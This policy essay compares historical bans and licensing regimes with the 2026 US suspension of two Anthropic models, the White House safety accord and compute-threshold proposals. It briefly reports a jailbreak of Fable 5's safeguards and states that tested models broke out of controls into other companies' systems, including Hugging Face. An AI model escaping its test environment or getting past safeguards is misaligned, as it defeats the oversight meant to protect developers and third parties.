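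China's ban had no lasting effect on the total computing power used to mine bitcoin worldwide. Between April and August 2021, the American share rose from 16.8 to 35.4 per cent and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent. By the end of the year, miners had restored nearly all the lost computing power. Bitcoin's design makes this likely, because the network pays out a fixed number of new coins however many machines are running. When Chinese miners switched off, the remaining miners earned more and had a reason to expand. A government worried about its own power grid might still count the ban as a success, but one worried about the climate should not. The Cambridge researchers mention a study that found the ban had made bitcoin's environmental footprint worse.

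### Nigerians trade with each other

After Nigeria's central bank cut crypto exchanges off from the banks in February 2021, customers paid one another directly. Exchanges such as Binance listed buyers' and sellers' offers and held the tokens until the seller confirmed payment.

The research firm Chainalysis estimated that Nigerians received $2.4 billion in crypto in May 2021, up from $684 million in December 2020. Much of the rise came from bitcoin's price, which had roughly doubled, but volume grew even after adjusting for that. Nigeria ranked eighth on the firm's index of crypto adoption in 2020, sixth in 2021, eleventh in 2022 and second in 2023, the last year of the ban.

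These figures are rough because the firm assigns activity to countries partly from web traffic, which would miss Nigerians who used VPNs, and because it changed how it calculated the index over those years. The naira was also losing value, which gave people a reason to hold dollar tokens whether or not banks would deal with exchanges. There is no good estimate of how much Nigerians would have traded without the ban, so we can't say what share of the trade moved to private transfers. We can safely say the ban did not shrink the market much, but it did deprive officials of the information in exchanges' bank records.

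### Drinking under Prohibition

No survey of American drinkers exists for 1920 to 1933, when the federal constitution banned the sale of alcohol. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* therefore estimates consumption from death rates, mental hospital records and crime statistics. By its estimates, drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level at the start of the ban, then rose to 60 to 70 per cent of that level over the next several years. Consumption just after repeal was almost the same as in the last years of the ban, and took about a decade to return to its earlier level.

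By 1933 Prohibition was probably preventing little drinking, unless other factors were holding drinking down when the ban ended. The Depression had left people with less money, and the newly legal drinks were taxed.

Other work by the same economist found smaller effects. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compared cirrhosis deaths across states and concluded that the national ban cut them by about 10 to 20 per cent, while earlier state bans had hardly any effect. Buyers in a dry state could often get alcohol from a neighbouring state. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) found that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. Miron thought one explanation might be that prices didn't rise much, because illegal sellers paid no taxes and followed no regulations.

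The estimates also depend on the baseline year. Drinking had already fallen before 1920, partly because of wartime limits on brewing and distilling, so comparing the 1920s with 1919 shows a smaller drop than comparing them with 1911. Cirrhosis deaths would have lagged behind any later recovery in drinking, so the 10 to 20 per cent estimate is more likely to overstate the ban's effect than to understate it.

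Repeal is easier to study because it came to different cities at different times. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) compares these cities and finds that repeal was associated with an 11.6 per cent fall in deaths from accidents other than car crashes, a category that includes poisoning. Bootleggers often sold drink made from industrial alcohol, which could kill. People who kept drinking during the ban were therefore in more danger than before, and measuring consumption alone would not show this.

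### Counting after the licence

Once a government has licensed an activity, the channelling rate is the share that goes through licensed firms, and the rest is leakage. Regulators have a reason to prefer high estimates of the rate, because these reflect well on their own record. Licensed firms can use low estimates to argue for looser limits on their games or tougher action against illegal rivals.

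Sweden opened its online gambling market to licensed competitors in 2019. Before that, by common estimates, foreign sites had roughly half of it. *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026), by the regulator Spelinspektionen, puts the channelisation rate, the share of gambling that takes place with licensed operators, at 86 per cent for 2023. SBC News' *Sweden channelisation rate falls to 84* (2026) reports a drop to 84 per cent for 2025. The target is 90 per cent. According to Blask, which sells data about gambling markets, the 84 per cent figure is the average of a player survey, which gave 89 per cent, and a web traffic analysis, which gave 78 per cent. The true rate could well be between the two, but averaging them is not evidence that it is. The fall of one point a year is much smaller than the gap between the methods, so the trend is informative only if the errors stay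 the same from year to year.

The operator ATG thinks the rate is nearer 73 per cent, according to Parameter (2026). Estimates of what unlicensed sites earn from Swedes range from 3.6 to 7.3 billion kronor. The regulator acknowledges that the measure is disputed.

The two sides disagree less about which kind of gambling is more often unlicensed. Focus Gaming News' *ATG says progress being made against unlicensed gambling in Sweden* gives official figures for the share that takes place with licensed firms, which is 92 to 96 per cent for sports betting and 72 to 82 per cent for online casinos. Tight rules may drive players away, as BOS, the trade association for online gambling firms, argues, but unlicensed sites are also easy to use. Of the 20 that Swedes visited most, 14 ran on software from companies that also supplied licensed firms, and eight offered direct payments with Swedish banks.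 Only five were on the regulator's blacklist. In June 2026 BOS itself called for stronger laws against unlicensed operators (SoloAzar's *BOS Calls for Stronger Measures Against Unlicensed Gambling in Sweden* (2026)).

Estimates are further apart in Germany. The joint gambling authority has put the illegal share of the online market at about a quarter, while an industry-commissioned study by Gunther Schnabl, an economist at Leipzig University, put it at about half. The states estimated illegal online casino revenue at €1 billion in 2018, the last figure from before they moved from a ban to licensing, and the authority's estimates since licensing have been around half that. The two figures come from different methods, so comparing them can't show that licensing shrank the illegal market.

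Norway offers a cleaner before-and-after comparison, though for a state monopoly and not a competitive market. Its operator began to offer online casino games in 2014. Between 2008–2013 and 2014–2018, the share of Norwegians who played such games, which are a risky form of gambling, rose from 1.6 to 5.6 per cent. The share using foreign sites rose only from 4.2 to 4.5 per cent, while consultants estimated that the European online market grew by 65 to 93 per cent between 2013 and 2018. Engebø and colleagues think the legal games limited the growth of foreign sites. However, Norway had also banned payments to foreign operators and their advertising, so those bans may be partly responsible.

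### Leakage in the worked example

In the illustration of 100 firms, a ban leaves a share s of the harmful firms in business, and licensing does better than the ban if the agency can examine more than 100(0.5 − s) firms. The measurements give a rough estimate of s if we use the share of an activity that survived a ban as a proxy.

| Ban | Share that carried on (s) | Licensing wins when k is above |
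|---|---|---|
| Norwegian slot machines, by players gained by foreign sites | 0.04 | 46 |
| Norwegian slot machines, by spending that other games replaced | 0.28 | 22 |
| US Prohibition, first years | 0.3 | 20 |
| British head-shop drugs, two years on | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chinese bitcoin mining inside China, January 2022 | 0.55 | 0 |
| US Prohibition, later years | 0.6–0.7 | 0 |

These thresholds depend on the invented assumption that 60 of the 100 firms do some good, which few people would say of head shops. If all 100 firms were harmful, licensing would do better than a ban only if the agency found and stopped more than 100(1 − s) of them. A British licensing agency would therefore have had to find and stop half of the sellers to match a ban that half of the users ignored. New Zealand's attempt to license such drugs suggests this would have been difficult. The second row also overstates Norway's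 leak, since much of the replacement spending went to legal games.

Norway eventually chose licensing over its own ban, but the licensed machines reported to a central server, so the supervisor could see every one. In the illustration, this corresponds to k = 100, where licensing does better than a ban for any value of s.

The two rows for Prohibition matter more together than separately. Early on, an agency would have needed to examine more than 20 firms for licensing to be worthwhile, but a few years later it would not have needed to examine any. Leakage can grow as suppliers learn to get around a ban, so a short ban could be sensible where a permanent one isn't.

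Some gambling goes to foreign sites under licensing too, so what matters is how much their share has fallen. If foreign sites had half of Sweden's online gambling before 2019 and have 16 per cent now, as the regulator estimates, the difference is 34 points, and licensing would be better than a ban above 16 examinations. If their share is now 27 per cent, as the operator ATG estimates, the difference is 23 points and the threshold is 27 examinations. Both thresholds are too low to make a ban look attractive to an agency of ordinary size.

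### Why some bans leaked more

Norway's ban on slot machines was easy to enforce because the machines were heavy and stood in public, and a foreign company couldn't supply one to a Norwegian kiosk without someone noticing. Only 0.7 per cent of Norwegians played online casino games or similar in 2005–2007, so most players had never tried the nearest substitute. More players would probably move online under the same ban today, because 58 per cent of Norwegian gamblers played online in 2019.

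Britain's head shops were just as easy to see, but the drugs were harder to detect. The police closed the shops, while the powder kept arriving by post from abroad and dealers who already had customers began selling it. Most casual users stopped, but people with a serious habit or few other pleasures had more reason to find a dealer, and prisoners had a drug that was hard to detect in a letter.

Chinese mining is a difficult case for the idea that a physical chokepoint is enough. Mines are large and hot and use a lot of electricity, and the state controls the grid. The ban worked quickly, but within months miners had returned at smaller, more scattered sites, some using off-grid power. Authorities have to keep watching a chokepoint for as long as the activity is profitable. According to Philpot, enforcement in Xinjiang was still reducing hidden mining in 2026, five years after the ban. Foreign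 suppliers explain why the worldwide total recovered, but not why so much mining stayed in China.

Banks were the wrong chokepoint for Nigeria's crypto ban because they couldn't recognise payments between customers as crypto trades. The exchanges were abroad, and customers needed only a phone to trade.

Five bans are too few to separate three explanations that tend to occur together. The absence of foreign suppliers fits best, since the one ban with little leakage is also the only one where nobody abroad could replace the product. Visibility seems to determine how fast a ban works and which sellers it removes. It has less effect on how many buyers give up, which depends on how much they want the product and how good the best substitute is.

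## How governments have restricted frontier AI so far

An AI model that runs only on its developer's servers is even easier to ban than Norway's slot machines were, because the developer can switch it off. In June 2026 the US government restricted two such models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and they went offline worldwide almost overnight. Officials then had to decide when to let them return, without an agreed test for whether a model was safe enough.

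### The order of 2 June

The Trump administration began the year opposed to most AI rules, but in May it signed agreements to test models from three more developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change of approach. Later that month, the White House abruptly postponed an executive order on the subject, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). President Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June.

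The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for seeing powerful models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, would measure models' hacking abilities with a classified test, and its director would decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom officials would help to choose. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

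The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lawyers had doubts from the start, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the scheme as "voluntary in form". Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week into the 60 days, when officials had published neither a framework nor a threshold.

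### The letter of 12 June

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying system. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help an attacker.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that, until further notice, it would need a Commerce Department licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

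The department was using export controls, which require companies to get permission before sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. An "is-informed" letter lets the department impose this requirement on one company, privately and immediately. Just Security notes that the department has fairly regularly used these letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), nobody had previously used export law to control the mere use of an AI model.

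Lutnick cited a regulation meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, and a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners regardless of country. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a customer use software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.

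Whether access to Fable 5 counts as an export depends on what the user receives. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer, not the model's weights or code. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this a stretch, because giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program doesn't count as an export under the rules, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

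Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter. The department withdrew the restrictions a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The order did not bar Americans from using either model. But it took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone.

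This is the company's own account, but the technical problem is easy to see. A website can usually guess a visitor's country from an internet address. That wouldn't have been enough, because the letter also covered foreigners living in the United States unless they were lawful permanent residents, and even Anthropic's foreign staff. An internet address can't distinguish a German student in Boston from an American at the next desk. To tell them apart, the company would have needed to inspect millions of people's documents and then stop Americans from sharing their accounts.

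Michael Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the letter was "tantamount to a blanket ban". He adds that some of the employees who built and maintained the models were foreigners. Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have helped Anthropic politically, since it made the letter's consequences visible to every customer. A company with a few weeks' notice might have kept verified American businesses online.

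The department had in effect made Anthropic responsible for border enforcement. The company couldn't tell permitted customers from prohibited ones, much as American banks couldn't tell legal bets from illegal ones and refused both. Anthropic had more reason than the banks to be cautious because the letter mentioned criminal penalties.

### A licence with no criteria

In economists' models, licensing requires an agency that can tell acceptable applicants from unacceptable ones. In June the Commerce Department required a licence without publishing any grounds for granting one. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about this. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what criteria the department would use to issue a licence or lift the requirement,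 how long a decision would take, and who in the administration would make it. They also asked whether other models on sale had the same abilities, and whether anyone had tested them by the same standard.

New Zealand's drug law had a similar defect, in that its licensing rule also prohibited the product. Drug makers there knew what evidence they had to provide but could not lawfully obtain it, whereas Anthropic did not know what evidence the department wanted.

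The department let the models return by dropping the licence requirement in two stages, without ever setting a standard. A letter of 26 June lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed restricted. The list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

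### Security or leverage

The department explained the letter weeks later, in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, answered questions from a House committee. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. He also confirmed that other departments had not conducted a review, and said none was required for a letter of this kind.

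Anthropic disputes that the danger justified the response. It tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same software flaws. All eight models it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If this is right, anyone who wanted that help could have got it elsewhere throughout the suspension. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to the report can check the results.

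Some critics saw politics in the decision. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had also refused requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Froman lists a third possible cause, that the company had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms firm without White House permission, and doubts that the public will ever learn which cause was decisive. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the decision was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

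The treatment of OpenAI is some evidence that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole reason. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, but on 26 June it announced that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to a few partners at the government's request. Anthropic, however, received an order rather than a request, so the earlier dispute may explain the severity of the response better than it explains the concern behind it. The administration's simpler explanation for the difference was that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously.

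The government had no standard for judging test results. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreement on how to measure the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and so no agreed point at which governments should act. The government also had no law written for the purpose, so it had to adapt one meant for exports. A shortage of staff explains little here, although Kessler's bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Writing one letter to one company takes hardly any staff, and CAISI tested the new safeguards within weeks.

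Since the suspension, Anthropic has been drafting such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would presumably score low on added ability. A government might reasonably hesitate to adopt a scale written by the companies it is judging, but in June the government had no alternative scale.

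### What ended the suspension

According to the official record, the controls ended because of safeguards and promises. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned "significant progress". When he announced the end of the controls, he referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" implies that something had changed.

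The safeguards may not have changed enough to explain the decision. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that strong, replacing them can't be the main reason that a model considered too dangerous for foreigners on 12 June was considered safe for them on 30 June. The new classifier also addresses only one known technique, and Anthropic thinks that no model can be made fully resistant.

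Anthropic's promises were broader. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms from a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. Anthropic has also offered early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

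Commercial pressure probably explains why Anthropic agreed to so much. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the government's ability to switch off its best product was a serious problem. That pressure fell on the company, so it can't directly explain why the department's officials gave way. They faced the customer's lawsuit, and their first concession came on the day by which the four members of Congress had asked for answers, though the timing may be a coincidence.

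There is less evidence that fear of foreign rivals drove the reversal. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that several outlets explained it this way, but calls this analysis, not the official explanation. European politicians did talk of an American "kill switch" and of the need for their own AI. Froman warned that other countries might choose Chinese models, which are less capable but can't be turned off by Washington. Nobody in the administration has publicly cited lost business as the reason for lifting the controls, whereas Singapore's prime minister did cite it when he allowed casinos. Regulatory competition is a possible but unproven explanation, and the agreement with Anthropic is the best-supported one.

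### GPT-5.6 and the charge of unwritten licensing

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch, then released it to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The list was secret, and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI described this as a short-term step and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The general release followed on 9 July, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

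On the day of the limited launch, Ball argued that the voluntary order was really an involuntary licensing regime. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complained that nobody knew the requirements for a licence, and meant this literally. The administration itself did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. (Ball has since joined OpenAI.)

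The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". It also dislikes formal approval systems, such as the Food and Drug Administration's control of new medicines, but considers this one worse in some respects. An agency that licenses drugs has to decide on technical grounds tied to particular risks. Congress defines its powers, and a company can see the reasons for a refusal and appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Cato also says the government relied on verbal evidence, without any reported expert evaluation, which conflicts with Kessler's testimony that the department had assessed the risks. The assessment is unpublished, so neither claim can be settled yet.

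Kessler's testimony also supports the critics' point that the scheme is not very voluntary, because a developer that refuses to join may face an export ban. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next developer declined to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

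The main argument for the department is that it had to act quickly and Congress had given it no better tools. Mayer Brown's lawyers observe that it used the tools it had and can still write more precise controls later. Secrecy also has some justification, since publishing a hacking test could show attackers what officials fear most or help a developer train a model to pass. But that is a reason to hide the test questions, and it doesn't explain why the process, the deadlines and the grounds for appeal should also be secret.

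The framework due in August was a chance to answer these complaints, but officials presented it to leading companies at the White House on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together its contents from people familiar with it. It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Companies should submit models nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies will review them for up to 30 days. During that time, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed access records and limits on the developer's own employees.

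The framework seems not to cover models with published weights, which include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Some smaller American developers fear that customers will prefer closed models because they appear to have government approval. The Hong Kong crypto platform JPEX showed what can go wrong when customers believe that regulators have approved a product. The worry here is milder, since smaller companies may just lose sales to larger ones.

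### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House also calls an accord on "Super Intelligence". By then several developers had admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, and some of the signatories had called for slower development.

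Under the voluntary White House AI safety accord, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company must monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in hacking and in biological and chemical threats. An internal team must check that these controls work, and an outside auditor must assess them independently. A committee of independent board members must receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems. According to Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026), the companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

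Several of the companies already did much of this. Deutscher points out that OpenAI had such controls when its model got past an internal barrier and broke into Hugging Face, so having them doesn't guarantee that they work. An outside auditor might notice a weak barrier earlier, but the company chooses the auditor, and the reports go to the company's own board. The published wording doesn't require anyone to send the reports to the government.

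Major AI developers face no penalty for breaking their safety commitments with the White House. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also reports that Trump thought the models were so complex that it was very hard for anyone to examine them. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch wrongdoers afterwards.

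The same reasoning led the options regulator to the opposite result, a ban, in 1978. An official who can't supervise an activity may forbid it, which is the better choice in Glaeser and Shleifer's model when the activity does more harm than good, or may trust the industry and punish offences later, so weak inspection alone doesn't determine the policy. Trump has repeatedly spoken of AI as a source of national power, and someone who believes its benefits are that large would choose to trust the industry.

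Two of the signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, called the commitment a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read this as a declaration of mission accomplished. The commitment leaves room for later "laws or regulations". Even Cato, which had attacked the June restrictions, was only partly satisfied. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the move towards self-regulation as "in many ways a positive step" but thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

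### How far the options ban is a parallel

The 1978 US options ban is the best-documented case of an agency forbidding what it could not supervise. The June 2026 suspension resembles it less than one might expect.

| | Commodity options, 1978 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What came before | Eighteen months of licensing | Ten days of an unfinished voluntary scheme |
| Who had to stop | Most firms selling options to the public | One company |
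| Reason given at the time | Fraud | None in the letter |
| What the agency lacked most | Staff and information | A standard and a law suited to the purpose |
| Condition for lifting | Agency shows Congress that it can regulate | Company makes security commitments |
| Time until a lawful return | About four years | Eighteen days |
| What followed | Published rules for a pilot on exchanges | An unpublished framework |

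The condition for lifting a ban matters most. Congress told the options regulator to prove it could supervise the trade before trading could resume, so the ban pressed the agency to improve. In 2026 only the developer had to meet conditions, so Commerce could lift the controls without having worked out how to judge the next model. The undefined terms in August suggest that it had not. When a Republican congressman asked in July whether Congress should review the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

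When the options regulator acted, it had already tried to license dealers and had records showing that the attempt had failed, including an unpublished complaint from its lawyers about drained resources. Commerce had no such experience because it had not tried to license models. It could have examined every company building frontier models, since there are so few, but it had no agreed way to recognise a dangerous model.

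In both cases a breach was easy to see. Commerce, for example, needed only to check whether foreigners could still use Fable 5. Both governments also ended up relying on private supervisors. Exchanges policed the 1982 options pilot and could lose permission to trade if they did it badly. Developers under the Joint Commitment need no such permission, so they cannot lose it by ignoring their auditors.

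Commerce might not have suspended the models if it had been better equipped. With a published severity scale, officials would have had to rate the Amazon finding and explain why weaker models with similar abilities stayed on sale. They might then have asked for a fix and left Fable 5 running. But if they aimed to discipline Anthropic, a scale would not have stopped them. The request to OpenAI makes it somewhat more likely that Commerce acted because it was poorly equipped, but there is much less evidence than in 1978, when congressional auditors had gone through the regulator's files.

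### Three states ask for disclosure

California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 lets AI developers design their own safety practices because they know most about their models, but requires them to disclose those practices and the evidence behind them (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). Government bodies then have the power to check the claims. New York and Illinois later adopted similar laws.

None of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Their purpose is partly to gather evidence for later rules. An agency that reads several years of safety reports might learn what a good one contains, much as Schleswig-Holstein learned about online slots from the server on which operators had to record every game. Regulators learn more slowly in California, though, because each company decides what goes in its report, while the German server recorded games automatically.

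The laws share the gap that troubled the federal government in June. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that they require a safety framework without guaranteeing that it is adequate. A developer can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. ARI wants federal minimum standards and an emergency power to halt a model. The halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to defend its letter before a judge by Monday 15 June.

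The reporting rules also have gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of California's law with the EU's AI Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. If a model tried and failed ten times to break out of its test environment, the state might hear nothing. Even if the eleventh attempt succeeded, the harm might fall short of the legal definition, as with Hugging Face.

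### Countries that host no frontier developer

Most governments can't switch off a frontier model or inspect the company that trains it. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU. They recorded whether each had provisions on assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. Their study is a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026, so the figures may change.

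Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in documents such as guidance and national strategies. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, so a regulator would have to argue that an older or broader law applied. Only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

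Schwab and colleagues found that almost every body responsible for testing AI models had been set up without power to act on its findings. If such a body discovered that a model gave dangerous help with a pathogen, it could publish a warning or tell a ministry, but could not order the developer to change anything. About four-fifths of all the authorities involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and their powers usually covered the businesses they already supervised, such as banks or online platforms. A financial regulator might be able to stop a bank from using a risky model, but not to question the company that built it.

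A related weakness is that the prohibitions address what people do with AI systems nearly four times as often as what the systems can do. For example, a country may forbid people to use AI to make a weapon without forbidding the sale of a model that could help them. Police can enforce the ban on use only after someone has tried to make a weapon. To enforce a ban on sales, an agency with the necessary access and skill would have to test the model before release. Schwab and colleagues conclude that enforcement "waits on harm".

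## What it would take to enforce a ban or a licence on frontier AI

An authority that wants to act before a model does harm has to learn about the model while it is still inside the company. A ban on training above a certain size requires the authority to measure how much computing a company uses. A licensing system requires it to judge what a model can do and how well its developer controls it. A compulsory wait between one model and the next requires it to find out what the company's staff are doing with the newest model. American lawmakers, companies and campaigners proposed rules of all three kinds in 2026.

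### Stopping all training

A complete stop would be the easiest rule to check. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposes a time-limited one in *How to pace the US frontier*, to be used until the government has something better. AI companies could use their chips only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. An inspector would need to check only whether each chip was serving a customer or idle, without judging whether a model was dangerous.

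A company could still use its service to customers to prepare for the next model, for example by paying an outside firm to produce training data with the current one. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. It concedes that engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. It thinks the government could impose a stop with almost no preparation. If the penalties were harsh, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to enforce it, though auditors with the access of a trusted employee would be better.

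A looser version would let some research continue. Companies might have to spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because most projects involve both. The AI Futures Project would instead require companies to publish all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be paying for work that also benefited its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the work had been published. But companies might keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at 5 per cent and raising the share if the method works.

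### How a compute line ages

Most proposals would allow training below a compute threshold. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, also uses the American figure of 10^26 operations. That threshold would leave out most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. He added that outsiders' estimates of training compute are usually too high.

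The computing threshold will also let through more capable models each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. If that continues, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

To show the effect on enforcement, the table gives how long clusters of different sizes would need to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today. Cluster size is measured in Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for comparing AI chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and the table assumes that a training run achieves 40 per cent of that.

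| Years from now | Operations needed | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 48 days | 16 months | 13 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days | 80 days | 2 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1 day | 13 days | 4 months |

These figures assume that the sixfold rate holds and that the new methods work on small clusters, and neither is certain. If both are right, a job that needs a large data centre today will need only a roomful of chips in three years.

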